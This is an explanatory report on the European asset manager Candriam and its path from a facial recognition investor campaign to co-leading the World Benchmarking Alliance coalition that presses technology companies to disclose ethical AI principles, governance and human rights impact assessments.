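# Candriam's role in the World Benchmarking Alliance coalition on ethical AI

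## How a benchmark finding led to an investor coalition, 2020 to 2022

Candriam is a European asset manager that invests money for clients such as pension funds and savers. It is one of four investors that co-lead the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, a campaign in which investors press technology companies to say publicly how they govern artificial intelligence. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit, launched the coalition in September 2022 with two other asset managers, Fidelity International and Boston Common, as lead investors. Candriam took part from 2022 as an ordinary member and became a co-lead in 2024, when its own campaign on facial recognition merged into the coalition.

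### Candriam and the World Benchmarking Alliance

At the end of 2025 Candriam managed €163 billion and had more than 600 staff (Candriam, 2026). It reported €177 billion under management as of 30 June 2026. It runs its portfolios from Luxembourg, Brussels, Paris and London. Its parent company is New York Life Investment Management, which belongs to the American insurer New York Life (Belfius, 2025). Belfius, a Belgian bank and insurance group, announced in 2025 that it would take a 33% stake in Candriam. Candriam classes about three quarters of the assets it manages as sustainability-related, so a visible record of pressing companies on social questions is probably also part of what it sells.

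A specialist team does most of this engagement with companies. Candriam's *2022 Engagement Annual Review* (2023) describes a five-analyst Engagement and Voting Team, in place since 2016. In 2022 the team coordinated direct contact with 336 companies and votes at 1,939 shareholder meetings, with help from the firm's sector analysts and fund managers.

WBA, founded in 2018, assesses 2,000 large companies on what they contribute to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, and publishes the results for free. It owns no shares and doesn't advise shareholders on how to vote, so it has little power over a company that ignores a poor score. Investors have that power, and they can use WBA's rankings instead of doing much of the research themselves.

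### What an investor can do

In investing, "engagement" is dialogue in which an investor asks a company to disclose or change something. The dialogue is private, and the company may decline it. The investor's influence comes from being an owner or lender. If a direct dialogue fails, Candriam says it may join or start a collective initiative, approach the company's main shareholders, vote against management (and announce the vote beforehand), file or support a shareholder resolution, or bar the company from its funds and possibly sell. It rarely takes these steps. In 2022 it closed 0.5% of its 427 direct dialogues, or about two, with a mark for escalation.

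The main argument for investors acting together is that a single manager usually owns only a small share of any large technology company. Candriam adds that many investors send companies near-identical questions, so one joint approach is more efficient for everyone. But joining a collective initiative commits a member to very little. Candriam says an investor may lead the exchanges with a company, actively support whoever leads, or stay "passive" and only add the weight of its assets. In 2022, the collective initiatives that Candriam supported held 2,074 dialogues with companies, excluding the mass surveys of CDP, an environmental disclosure organisation. Candriam led, co-led or took an active part in 180 of these dialogues, just under 9%.

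In the same review, Sophie Deleuze, Candriam's lead analyst for engagement and voting, wrote of an "explosion of collaborative initiatives" and complained that some fade away without checking their own milestones. Candriam still joined twenty new initiatives that year, including WBA's work on ethical AI.

### The benchmark and the 20 companies

WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark assesses large hardware makers, telecoms operators, and software and IT service firms. It covered 100 companies in its first edition in 2020, 150 in the second in December 2021, and 200 in the third in 2023. WBA scores each company in four areas: access to digital technology, digital skills, safe use and digital rights, and open and ethical innovation, which includes questions about AI.

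WBA does not inspect a company's systems or audit its decisions. It relies on information that is public or that the company volunteers, according to a case study published by PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network. Its staff look for specific things in that material and award fractions of a point for each. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), the coalition's first progress report, gives the weights for the 2023 edition:

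- 0.25 for a publicly available ethical AI framework
- 0.25 if the framework includes human rights
- 0.10 for a committee dedicated to ethics
- 0.15 for a committee that explicitly considers ethics in research and development or AI

The method makes companies comparable and lets anyone check a score, but it measures disclosure rather than conduct. Spotify, for example, had an internal algorithmic policy and had published a good deal of research on responsible AI, along with lessons from an assessment of its own algorithms. WBA still counted it among the companies without AI principles because the policy was not public. A company could also get credit for principles it publishes but ignores.

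In the 2021 edition, only 20 of the 150 companies, or 13%, disclosed a commitment to a set of ethical AI principles. Nearly all the companies in the benchmark develop, buy, sell or use AI, and many wrote pages about its benefits, but few mentioned risks. The number with principles was not rising much by itself. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* reports that, of the 100 companies in the first edition, 14 had public principles in the first benchmark and 15 in the second.

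The often-repeated figure of 20 companies is uncertain. In its 2023 progress report, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) used a starting point of 33, which it assigned in one place to the 2021 benchmark and in another to the coalition's launch in 2022. Yet its launch announcement gave the number "to date" as 20. Some companies may have published principles in between, or WBA may have found documents it had missed. A baseline of 20 makes the later rise, and so the coalition's apparent achievement, look larger than WBA's more cautious baseline of 33 does.

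### The investor statement

A group of investors responded to the finding with a request, set out in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022), which is about a page long. The statement says that AI can improve medical diagnosis and widen access to finance, but that it can also lead to bias and discrimination, invasion of privacy, denial of individual rights, and results that are unsafe or that nobody can explain. The signatories argue that if companies neglect principles, they risk their reputation and revenue, and society as a whole faces "tremendous risk".

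An asset manager has to justify its actions by its clients' interests, so it needs the statement's financial argument in order to sign. That argument is less developed than the one about people's rights, with no estimate of the losses and no example of a company that suffered them. In its own review, Candriam similarly described the lack of a commitment as a risk both to its investments and to people's basic rights.

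The signatories encouraged companies to adopt policies and mechanisms for ethical AI, guided by respect for human rights. As a first step, they asked only that each company commit publicly to following ethical principles when it develops and applies AI. They did not set a deadline, prescribe a list of principles or threaten to use their votes. A company could meet the request by publishing one document on its website. That made it easy for a large and mixed group of investors to sign, and for WBA to check compliance, since its benchmark already recorded whether such a document existed.

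Sources give different dates for the statement. WBA's launch announcement, its 2023 progress report and the PRI case study all give April 2022, but the document itself is dated July 2022 and refers to investor participants "as of July 2022". The text invites other investors to add their names, so the coalition most likely published it in April and reissued it in July with more signatories.

### The launch and the first phase

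WBA had created the Collective Impact Coalition format a year earlier. It describes such a coalition as a group of investors, civil society organisations and others who work for a limited time on one problem that a benchmark has exposed. WBA supplies the evidence and convenes the members, and the members approach the companies.

The coalition on AI launched publicly on 27 September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Launch event for the Collective Impact Coalition for digital inclusion* (2022) was a round table held alongside the UN General Assembly. An analyst from Fidelity International moderated, and the speakers came from the Canadian foreign ministry, Aviva Investors and two civil society groups. Candriam was not on the programme. In the accompanying press release, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) named Fidelity and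 Boston Common as lead investors and did not mention Candriam.

The coalition's two leads differed greatly in size, so a firm evidently did not need large assets to lead. In mid-2022, Fidelity reported $665.2 billion in total assets and Boston Common reported $4.6 billion, less than a thousandth of the coalition's combined total.

Civil society groups formed a separate arm under the non-profit Women at the Table and signed their own text, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Joint Statement on the Responsible and Ethically beneficial design, development and use* of AI. It makes a nearly identical request, for a commitment disclosed from the highest level of management, but the groups base their case on rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, without mentioning revenue or reputation. They also want principles built into the whole life cycle of an AI system.

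Before the launch, in August 2022, WBA began writing to the 130 companies that had no disclosed principles, and seven replied immediately. Investors then approached 44 of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark during what the coalition now calls Phase I, concentrating on those without public principles. They chose companies from their own portfolios, where they had some standing to make requests. The companies were in the United States, Europe, Asia and emerging markets, including China.

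Investors asked companies four main questions: how they defined AI and where it fit in their business strategy, how they considered ethics when developing and deploying it, who was responsible for overseeing those ethical considerations, and whether they were considering a public commitment to principles. Only the last question corresponds to the request in the statement. The other three gave investors information about companies' internal practices that the benchmark could not provide.

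Accounts differ on how many investors belonged to the coalition at this stage. The figures below come from the launch release, the 2023 progress report, the PRI case study and a later World Benchmarking Alliance web page, *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*. A guest contributor wrote the case study for PRI's 2025 awards, and it is not an independent count.

| Account | Investors | Combined assets | Other members |
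|---|---|---|---|
| World Benchmarking Alliance, launch release, September 2022 | 29 | $6.3 trillion | 39 members in all |
| World Benchmarking Alliance, progress report, September 2023 | 33 in the summary, 34 in the text, 32 in the list of names | $6.9 trillion | 12 civil society groups |
| PRI, case study for the 2025 awards | 32 | $6.9 trillion | 12 civil society groups |
| World Benchmarking Alliance, later web page | 33 | none for 2022 | 12 civil society groups, but 44 members in all |

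Most of the gap comes from timing. WBA counted 29 institutions at the launch (or 31, as it is unclear whether that count includes the two leads). A few more joined over the following year, and later accounts gave the larger membership as the figure for September 2022. Similarly, the web version of WBA's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* shows a total that has risen to $6.9 trillion but is still labelled July 2022. The best supported number for Phase I as a whole is 32, which matches the list of names and, with the 12 civil society groups, gives the total of 44. The other two figures, 33 and 34, look like errors or late changes.

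The coalition's asset totals, which run into the trillions, cover everything its members manage, including bonds, property and shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI. They do not show how much of any technology company the members owned, so they are a poor guide to how many votes the members could have cast against a board.

### Candriam's part in 2022

Candriam listed WBA's statement and WBA's engagement separately in its review for 2022 and said it had joined both that year. It had already supported a collective engagement on companies' accountability for digital rights since 2018. Candriam classified the AI work under the aim of influencing companies' practice, although the coalition's immediate request was for disclosure.

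Candriam described its role as "Mix of Support", a label it uses when its part varies between target companies and may be active, passive or leading. In the coalition's first year it was lead investor for only one company, a Chinese manufacturer of technology hardware that it did not name, and that dialogue continued into 2023. It did not lead the coalition itself, and WBA's membership list of September 2023 shows it among the ordinary investors, with only Fidelity and Boston Common marked as co-leads. Candriam's larger effort on AI in 2022 was the campaign on facial recognition, where it described itself as "Lead and Coordinator".

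## From facial recognition to co-leading the coalition, 2021 to 2025

Candriam became one of the coalition's leaders through its own campaign on facial recognition technology (FRT), which it started a year and a half before WBA launched the coalition. FRT is software that identifies people or verifies their identity from an image of the face.

### The paper and the investor statement of 2021

The campaign began in March 2021 with a guide for investors, *Facial Recognition and Human Rights* (Chekroun, Deleuze and Stevenart, 2021). The guide explains that a system finds a face in an image, turns features such as the spacing of the eyes into data, and compares the data with another face to estimate the probability that the two match. Companies sell this for authentication (checking that you are who you claim to be, as when a phone unlocks), identification (working out who a stranger is) and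 categorisation (guessing someone's age, gender, race or mood).

The authors, three Candriam analysts, were worried about four things:

- **Accuracy.** In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft after software wrongly identified him. Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time would misidentify 100 people a day in a city that films 100,000.
- **Bias.** In a 2018 test, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people whom police had previously arrested. A disproportionate number of the 28 were African American.
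- **Consent.** A camera can scan people who don't know it is there, and developers have trained systems on photos without asking the people in them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about this in Illinois.
- **Misuse.** Chinese authorities have used the technology to track the Uighurs, a largely Muslim minority. In Moscow, corrupt officials sold access to the city's cameras for as little as $470.

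These concerns call for different remedies. A more accurate system would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also be better at tracking a minority. So investors had to ask who was buying the product as well as ask companies to improve it.

Candriam expected to have the most influence over companies whose shares or bonds it already held. Michael Connor, who runs Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns, was less hopeful. He wrote in a guest contribution to the paper that the big technology companies had largely refused to admit there was a problem despite years of shareholder pressure.

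Candriam's *Investor Statement on Facial Recognition*, dated 10 June 2021, has 52 signatories with $4.8 trillion in assets. The signatories asked companies to disclose how accurate their technology is, as measured by a recognised scientific body, and where their image databases come from. They also asked companies to show that they monitor for bias, vet customers before supplying them, and give victims a way to complain and obtain a remedy. These requests were much more demanding than WBA's request a year later that companies publicly commit to principles.

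The lower figures of 50 investors and $4.5 trillion in some accounts come from a Candriam press release issued two days earlier, *50 Global Investors Representing More Than US$4.5 Trillion Assets Under Management Commit* (2021), and from news stories published the same day, such as the Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2021). By June 2022, 55 investors with over $5 trillion in assets had signed.

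### How the campaign ran

A smaller group of the signatories carried out the engagement. Its terms of reference, Candriam's *Investor Engagement on Facial Recognition 2021* (2021), made Candriam the organiser and secretariat. Candriam set the timetable, ran the meetings, had the final say on publications, spoke for the group in public and could remove members who did not do their share. Other investors could lead the dialogue with a particular company, depending on how much of it they owned and how close to it they were based. Members agreed not to name the target companies in public unless the group decided to praise a company or to escalate.

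The plan had two rounds of dialogue. In the first, investors would learn what companies did and identify good practice. In the second, they would press companies to adopt it, and in spring 2023 they would decide whether to escalate against any of them.

Candriam's interim report, *Investor Engagement on Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition Technology* (September 2022), covers the first round. Candriam had sent the statement to about 60 companies and then invited 15 of them to talk. Eight were in North America, five in Asia and two in Europe; nine made software and three made semiconductors. Twenty other investors took part, and the conversations ran from December 2021 to May 2022. Typically, three or more investors met company staff responsible for areas such as ethics, law or technology.

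On its campaign web page, Candriam describes this as extensive dialogue with 15 companies. That is generous, because the interim report records that some companies answered only by email or not at all. Candriam's *2024 Annual Engagement and Voting Report* (2025) later gave a total of 30 companies for the whole campaign without explaining the increase. The larger number may include the second round.

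Much less is known about that second round. Candriam promised results in 2023, but its campaign page still describes them as forthcoming. Its account in the 2024 report gives totals for the campaign but no separate results. The published evidence therefore shows what investors learned from companies, but very little about whether the investors caused any company to change.

### What the investors found

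The interim report also serves as Candriam's paper on best practice, with recommendations after each group of findings. All the companies had some form of human rights policy, but very few policies mentioned the risks of AI and none mentioned facial recognition. However, Candriam (2022) said in the accompanying press release that four of the 15 companies included facial recognition in their policies. The report is probably the better source, since the investors in the working group approved its text.

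Software companies had the strongest practices. Semiconductor companies showed little interest in how customers might misuse their products, even when they had developed chips specifically for facial recognition. Some told investors that selling to authorised customers in authorised countries was enough. The investors suggested that a company may feel less responsible the further it is from the final use of its product.

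Most of the companies that spoke to investors had submitted their algorithms for independent testing, mainly by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Few looked into what their customers might do with the technology. Training for customers lasted from a few hours to two days and covered how to operate the system, with no warnings about misuse. The report is unclear about consent, which the 2021 paper had put "at the heart of the problem". The companies that answered said their image databases were "free of consent", which could mean either that nobody had consented or that consent was not required.

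Candriam and its partners recommended that companies:

- pause sales to law enforcement until there is strong regulation
- restrict software that sorts people into categories
- publish the source and size of their image databases
- have a person check any result with serious consequences
- offer people an alternative to having their face scanned

The report singled out three companies for good practice. Microsoft published principles for facial recognition in 2018 and in June 2022 withdrew tools that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age. Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, designed its software to advise people rather than act on its own, and built in a step that encourages a second person to review a match. Thales's passport gates at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris compare a traveller's face with the image in the travel document, not with a database,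 and delete the data afterwards.

These case studies are useful examples but weak evidence of the campaign's influence. Microsoft had adopted its principles and paused sales to US police before the campaign existed. The case studies also rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, and confidentiality keeps most of the other twelve anonymous, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Candriam acknowledged that some requests in the 2021 statement, such as effective complaint procedures for victims, "remain untouched".

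### The merger of 2024

In early 2024 Candriam merged the campaign into WBA's coalition, which was shifting its focus from published AI principles to how companies apply them. Candriam said in its 2024 report that it did so because companies should not have to answer the same questions twice and because facial recognition is part of the wider subject of AI. In WBA's announcement, Benjamin Chekroun, who had run much of the campaign for Candriam, said the coalition had "the resources, the expertise and the investor backing" to influence major technology companies.

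The worry about duplication was reasonable. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition's second progress report, notes that companies facing several separate investor groups are more likely to cite "engagement fatigue" and not reply. The two efforts also shared investors. Boston Common, for example, had signed Candriam's statement and taken part in its dialogues while co-leading the coalition. Workload may have mattered too, as Candriam was narrowing its engagement at the time. Its direct dialogues with companies fell from 427 in 2022 to 273 in 2024.

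But the two campaigns had fewer targets in common than this argument implies. The 2021 paper lists 34 main companies in the facial recognition market. Only six (Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent) appear on WBA's list of companies the coalition approached between 2022 and 2025. Specialists such as Clearview AI and Idemia are missing, as are the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Of the three companies Candriam had praised (Microsoft, Motorola Solutions and Thales), only Microsoft is on the list. The coalition chooses its targets from the 200 large companies in WBA's benchmark, so few small or private vendors are eligible.

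According to WBA, the merger brought in members who had already sought dialogue with facial recognition vendors, and allowed investors to tailor their approach to those vendors. WBA announced that Candriam would coordinate this work within the coalition. Of the 20 investors that had joined Candriam in the first round of dialogues, 14 are on the coalition's December 2025 membership list, though Boston Common and probably others were already members before the merger. Domini, Railpen and New Zealand's state pension fund are among the six that are not on the list.

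The campaign's specific requests are harder to trace. The coalition's published questions for 2024 and 2025 cover AI principles, oversight, impact assessments and risk management, but do not mention facial recognition. A company could answer them well and still sell the technology to the police. However, the coalition also asks for human rights impact assessments, especially for high-risk uses, and a serious assessment of a facial recognition product would have to consider bias and misuse. WBA's 2025 report does not report results for facial recognition separately, so it is unclear how much of the tailored work took place.

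Candriam's own records show the same shift. Its *2023 Annual Engagement Statistics* (2024) lists the facial recognition campaign and WBA's work on ethical AI separately. In the list for 2024, only the WBA entry remains. By 2026, Candriam was discussing in *Why we can't ignore AI governance* whether boards and executives have the authority to stop companies deploying the most advanced AI systems when they cannot manage the risks.

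In return, Candriam's partners got a larger coalition, supported by WBA's researchers. Candriam had been the sole organiser of its own campaign and had the final say on what the group published, but it now shared the lead with other investors.

### Who leads the coalition

Candriam joined the coalition's Steering Committee as part of the same reorganisation. WBA reports the seat and the merger together but does not say that the seat was a condition of the merger. The campaign is the clearest reason for choosing Candriam over the other ordinary members. Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, became the fourth co-lead in 2025. WBA said this recognised Amundi's years of support for responsible AI governance.

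| Co-lead investor | Joined the coalition | Co-lead since |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity International | 2022 | 2022 |
| Boston Common | 2022 | 2022 |
| Candriam | 2022 | 2024 |
| Amundi | 2022 | 2025 |

Candriam became a co-lead of the coalition after first joining it. Its press release of October 2022 said only that it had "joined" a coalition led by WBA. PRI gives the same order of events in its account of the coalition's 2025 award, with Candriam "and subsequently Amundi" joining the two original leads. This order is easy to miss because WBA's 2025 membership list marks all four firms as "co-lead" without dates, and Candriam's annual report mentions its current role close to an account of work that began in 2021.

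Candriam's lists for 2023 and 2024 both describe its role as "Mix of support", although it was a co-lead by 2024. The label therefore does not show when Candriam became a co-lead.

The four investors lead only the investor side. Civil society groups have their own steering committee, which Women at the Table now shares with Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian organisation.

Chekroun is the main link between Candriam's campaign and its role in the coalition. According to *Benjamin Chekroun*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, he traded and managed convertible bonds for nearly two decades before joining Candriam in 2018, and he moved to its voting and engagement team in 2020. He co-wrote the facial recognition paper in 2021, then spoke for the campaign when Candriam announced the investor statement and when it published the interim report. He has been Candriam's Lead Engagement Analyst since 2025.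 The programme for the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Launch of the 2025 Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI Progress Report* (2025), an online event on 10 December, lists him as one of four people presenting the findings, alongside speakers from WBA, Boston Common and Amundi.

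## What the coalition asks, of whom, and what Candriam does, 2024 to 2025

In its first phase, the coalition asked companies only for a public commitment to ethical AI principles. In February 2024 its investors, who by then managed over $8.5 trillion, asked for more in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024). They argued that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, had made both the benefits and the harms of AI more pressing within two years, so publishing principles was no longer enough.

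### The four requests

The signatories ask each company to put four things in place and disclose them publicly:

1. ethical principles that guide how it develops, deploys or buys AI
2. strong governance and oversight of AI, from development through to use
3. evidence of how it applies the principles, through tools and programmes that suit its business, down to individual products and services
4. impact assessments of its AI, above all human rights impact assessments (HRIAs), especially for high-risk uses

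An HRIA is a structured study of how a product or activity may harm people's rights, and of what the company will do about it. As in 2022, the signatories set no deadline and did not say what they would do if a company refused.

The statement does not define a good answer, but investors had a set of questions and metrics for that purpose, which the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) printed in the annex of its 2025 progress report. Five of the questions come from WBA's 2024 assessment, and a researcher can answer most of them by looking for a document. The other items describe what investors hope to find, and many require judgement. Investors used the set flexibly because some items suit certain companies better than others.

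For the first request, WBA checks whether a company has published its own principles in a standalone document, whether they apply to the whole group, and whether the company clearly commits to them. It also checks whether the principles include respect for human rights. Investors want the policy to fit the company's business model and to cover topics such as accountability, transparency, human intervention and explainability (whether anyone can say why a system produced a given result). They also want to see a link between the policy and daily practice. WBA's example of good practice is SAP, a German software company, whose ethics policy covers all the AI it develops or deploys, including systems from partners and other suppliers.

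On governance, WBA asks only whether a committee oversees ethical AI. Investors ask for much more:

- a board that takes responsibility for AI and has training in it
- clear lines of responsibility up to top executives
- a mix of internal and external experts from varied backgrounds
- a mandate to veto or change AI products, both new and existing
- published information about the work, such as decisions and case studies

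The veto is probably the hardest of these for a company to grant, because without one a committee can only advise. SAP's executive board is accountable for the effects of AI, with support from a steering committee on AI ethics and an external advisory panel.

The third request, evidence of implementation, is the broadest. Investors expect a company to manage AI risks through its ordinary risk systems, in each business unit and across the group, over the whole life of a product. They point companies to the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They also expect evidence of effective "red-teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, preferably with outside help. The annex does not define "effective", so two investors could judge the same company differently. Candriam adds staff training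 and alert systems to the list. SAP, again an example, puts every AI project through an ethics assessment and turns down those that fail. It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years.

Under the fourth request, a good human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a regular process rather than a single study. The company should consult a range of affected groups, bring in outside expertise where needed, publish a summary of the scope and recommendations, and act on the risks it finds. An HRIA starts with the people affected, whereas ordinary risk management can consider only harm to the company.

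Microsoft has come closest among the platform companies. Some of its shareholders were concerned that government agencies were using its products to abuse people's rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate, and published the scope, method, findings and recommendations. According to WBA, no other platform company has released detailed findings from a human rights impact assessment.

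### The companies and the working groups

In the 2024 statement, investors said they would extend their work to all 200 companies in the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) Digital Inclusion Benchmark. By the end of 2025 they had reached fewer than half, though the exact number is uncertain. In its progress report, WBA gives 81 companies in one passage and 76, the figure Candriam uses, in several others, while its table of every company that investors tried to engage lists 77. The figure of 81 may include companies that investors selected but never contacted, though WBA does not explain the difference.

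Most of the companies come from three industries, and each of these has a working group:

| Industry | Companies approached | Examples | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and chips | 20 | ASML, Nvidia, Samsung, TSMC | Yes |
| Telecoms | 20 | Orange, Telstra, Verizon, Vodafone | Yes |
| Software and platforms | 17 | Alibaba, Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent | Yes, for platforms |
| Others, such as retail, entertainment and transport | About 20 | Airbnb, eBay, Netflix, Uber | No |

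WBA set up the working groups in 2024 and 2025 because companies in different industries have very different responsibilities for AI. A social media company decides what its algorithms show to users, whereas a chip maker may never learn what its customers build. Companies in the same industry also tend to give investors similar answers. In the groups, investors compare those answers, share what companies have newly disclosed, and discuss whether a given standard makes sense for the industry. They can then ask the companies better questions.

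The hardware group faces the most basic disagreement, over whether its companies need an ethical AI commitment at all. Many told investors that they did not, because they made only limited use of AI in their own operations. One chip company said it only made products efficient, fast and reliable for those who develop the algorithms. Candriam had heard much the same from chip makers during its facial recognition campaign. The argument is somewhat persuasive for companies that make equipment for chip factories, and WBA concedes that the relevance of AI ethics there "can be difficult to evidence". It is less so for chip designers, since Nvidia and Qualcomm have both published detailed policies on ethical AI.

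Discussions with platform companies have moved on to practice. Investors asked the companies for case studies and figures to show that their risk management works, and asked how they assess the most serious risks, such as harm to children or the use of their products in conflict zones. Investors also asked who is responsible when a user modifies a company's model, and whether people can refuse to have their data used for generative AI.

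### What Candriam does as co-lead

According to Candriam's *2025 Annual Engagement and Voting Report* (2026), the firm held regular calls with the coalition's investors in 2025, led the telecom group, helped run webinars with AI experts, and talked to companies in its own portfolios.

Investor members hold quarterly calls to report on their dialogues and raise problems. Between calls, WBA's staff collect written reports from members and maintain a shared platform that records progress with each company, so an investor about to contact a company can find out what others have already asked. Candriam leads the calls with the other three co-leads, and its report does not separate its contribution from theirs.

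Leading the telecom group is the only task that Candriam does not describe as shared. Candriam was already leading the group by March 2025, when it published its report for 2024. It says the aim is to give other investors practical insights for their own conversations with operators, so the leader does not necessarily speak to each company. The evidence for this role comes from Candriam itself, as WBA's progress report does not name the leader of any working group.

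The webinars in 2024 and 2025 included speakers from outside the investment industry, among them the digital rights group Access Now, the AI safety expert Luca Belli, and two researchers, Zak Rogoff and Min Aung, who had worked with the research project Ranking Digital Rights on methods for scoring technology companies. Topics included how to assess the effects of AI on human rights and how to set standards for companies outside the core technology industry. Candriam says only that it "contributed to the running" of the webinars and does not specify which ones.

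Candriam uses its own dialogues with companies in its portfolios to learn how they perform on AI, encourage better practice, and inform its investment research. It does not report the number of these dialogues separately from the coalition's, and its reports often use "we" for both the firm and the coalition. For example, Candriam says "we" have held calls with 52 companies since 2022, but 52 is WBA's count of companies that responded in any way to any coalition investor. Only 31 of them agreed to a meeting.

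Co-leading the coalition does not give Candriam authority over other members. Candriam states that the coalition does not coordinate investment strategy, portfolios or votes, and that each investor decides independently. A co-lead can arrange a call or suggest a question, but it cannot commit the members, who together represented $11.3 trillion in November 2025, to vote against a board.

### Lead, active and passive roles

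Co-leading the coalition also differs from leading the dialogue with a particular company. In those dialogues, Candriam may lead, actively support another investor or only add its assets to the total that the investors represent. According to Candriam's *2025 Annual Engagement Report* (2026), a companion volume of statistics, investors divide these roles according to their expertise, their relationship with the company, how close they are to it and their influence. Candriam still reports a mix of all three roles for its work with the coalition.

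Across all its collective initiatives in 2025, Candriam co-led 41 dialogues, up from 27 the year before. It took an active part in another 62 and was a passive supporter in 761 cases, including public statements and letters. So it had a leading or active role in about 12% of the total. Candriam attributes the increase to a deliberate shift towards work where it can contribute directly. It does not say how many of the 41 belonged to the AI coalition. It also counts attempts to contact a company as dialogues, so the figures do not show how many companies answered.

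### Which companies Candriam handled

The only company on record as assigned to Candriam is an unnamed Chinese hardware manufacturer, in 2022. For 2024 and 2025, neither WBA's progress report nor the accounts of AI work in Candriam's annual reports link Candriam to particular companies. WBA's table records whether each company responded to investors, but not which investor approached it. Candriam's report for 2024 mentions meetings with 24 large technology companies, including internet platforms, telecom operators and chip makers, but does not name them.

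A record that Candriam spoke to a company is not evidence that it handled the company for the coalition. *Actief aandeelhouderschap* ("active share ownership"), published by the Dutch insurer Klaverblad, lists dialogues between Klaverblad's asset managers and companies whose bonds the insurer owns. The entries, which appear to be Candriam's for 2023, include direct dialogues with Apple, Infineon, Capgemini and SAP, all of which are on the coalition's list of targets. But the conversation with Apple was about its supply chain, and the one with Infineon was about employee representatives on the board. Those with Capgemini and SAP were part of a general review of software companies, under the headings of business ethics, energy and working conditions.

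In 2024 Candriam actively supported a private letter asking the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for an HRIA of its AI-driven targeted advertising, which brought in 75% of Alphabet's revenue in 2023. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder organisation, started the letter, and Candriam lists it separately from the coalition's work, although Alphabet is one of the coalition's targets and the subject matches the coalition's fourth request.

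Telecom companies made up about 3%, or roughly seven, of the 237 companies that Candriam contacted individually in 2025. That figure includes contacts on every subject, from climate to pay. Candriam may have led other telecom dialogues through the coalition, but its published totals do not break those down by company.

### The response from telecom operators

Investors approached 20 telecom operators, and the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) reports that 15 agreed to discuss their AI practices. WBA does not list the 15 together, but its table marks these operators as responsive: BCE, BT, Comcast, Eutelsat, KPN, Millicom, Orange, SK Telecom, Spark New Zealand, Swisscom, Tele2, Telenor, Telstra, Verizon and Vodafone. The table does not show how extensive each exchange was, so some may have been only brief acknowledgements.

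The five that WBA counts as unresponsive are:

- América Móvil (Mexico)
- Bharti Airtel (India)
- Deutsche Telekom (Germany)
- Jio (India)
- MTN (South Africa)

Deutsche Telekom is the most important absence. It is one of three operators on the list with annual revenue above $100 billion, and the other two, Verizon and Comcast, spoke openly with investors. It is also developing its own large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whereas most operators mainly deploy AI for customers and businesses.

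The choice of companies affects the result slightly. WBA groups Rogers, a Canadian operator, with entertainment and streaming companies. Rogers did not respond either, and including it would make the count 15 out of 21.

All five unresponsive operators did give feedback to WBA's researchers for the benchmark, which covers much more than AI. Some had also answered other investor groups on related subjects. This suggests they were not refusing all outside scrutiny, and that a different approach might work. WBA draws a similar lesson and recommends that investor groups keep each other better informed.

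The operators that did talk often said more about how they use AI than about safeguards. They commonly use it to manage networks, predict when equipment will fail and serve customers. Some have long published principles and even detailed guidelines, but many have not disclosed basic principles, and only a few report human rights impact assessments of their AI.

### Spark New Zealand against the four requests

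WBA presents two operators as examples of good practice, Spark New Zealand and Australia's Telstra. Telstra's case is mainly about caution. The company delayed Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying model ran on computers in the region, and it keeps certain employees and customer data away from the tool. Spark's case covers more of what investors ask for, so it is a better test of the four requests. The table compares the practices WBA reports with the metrics in its annex.

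| Request | What Spark reportedly does | What the account lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Has AI principles and a separate policy on generative AI; staff must review both before joining its generative AI pilots | Whether the principles are public; whether they include human rights |
| Governance | Gives senior leaders ownership of changes in their areas; a "Leadership Squad" oversees the work | Any role for the board; outside experts; a power of veto; published decisions |
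| Implementation | Trains staff; requires an assessment of outside AI suppliers; has a central team for in-house AI; monitors models for bias | Red-teaming; figures that show whether the controls work |
| Impact assessment | Requires a privacy assessment when a model may use data in a new way | An HRIA; consultation with affected people; a published summary |

Spark does best on implementation. It has controls at several points, from buying a tool to using it daily. An employee who wants to buy AI from a supplier must submit an assessment of the supplier's security, privacy and AI safety. A central team of specialists is responsible for applying the principles consistently to models that Spark builds itself, and a dashboard alerts staff when a model breaks the rules on bias. A standard checklist for signing off models was still unfinished.

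Spark partly meets the first two requests. It has principles, but WBA mentions only internal channels for sharing them, such as training and the staff intranet. Senior managers oversee AI, but WBA's account doesn't show that anyone independent of them can stop a product. The gaps may be in the short case study rather than in Spark's practice, and an investor could fill some of them by asking one question or checking the company's website.

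The fourth gap is more serious because a privacy assessment covers only part of what an HRIA covers. Suppose an operator used a model to decide which new customers must pay a deposit. A privacy assessment would examine whether the company may use the data this way, and bias monitoring might reveal that the model treats one group worse than another. An HRIA would also examine what happens to people who cannot pay and so lose access to a phone, whether they can challenge the decision, and what they say about it. The company would then have to publish at least a summary of its findings. WBA does not report that Spark has done this for any of its AI systems.

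## What the engagement achieved, and where it stalled, 2022 to 2026

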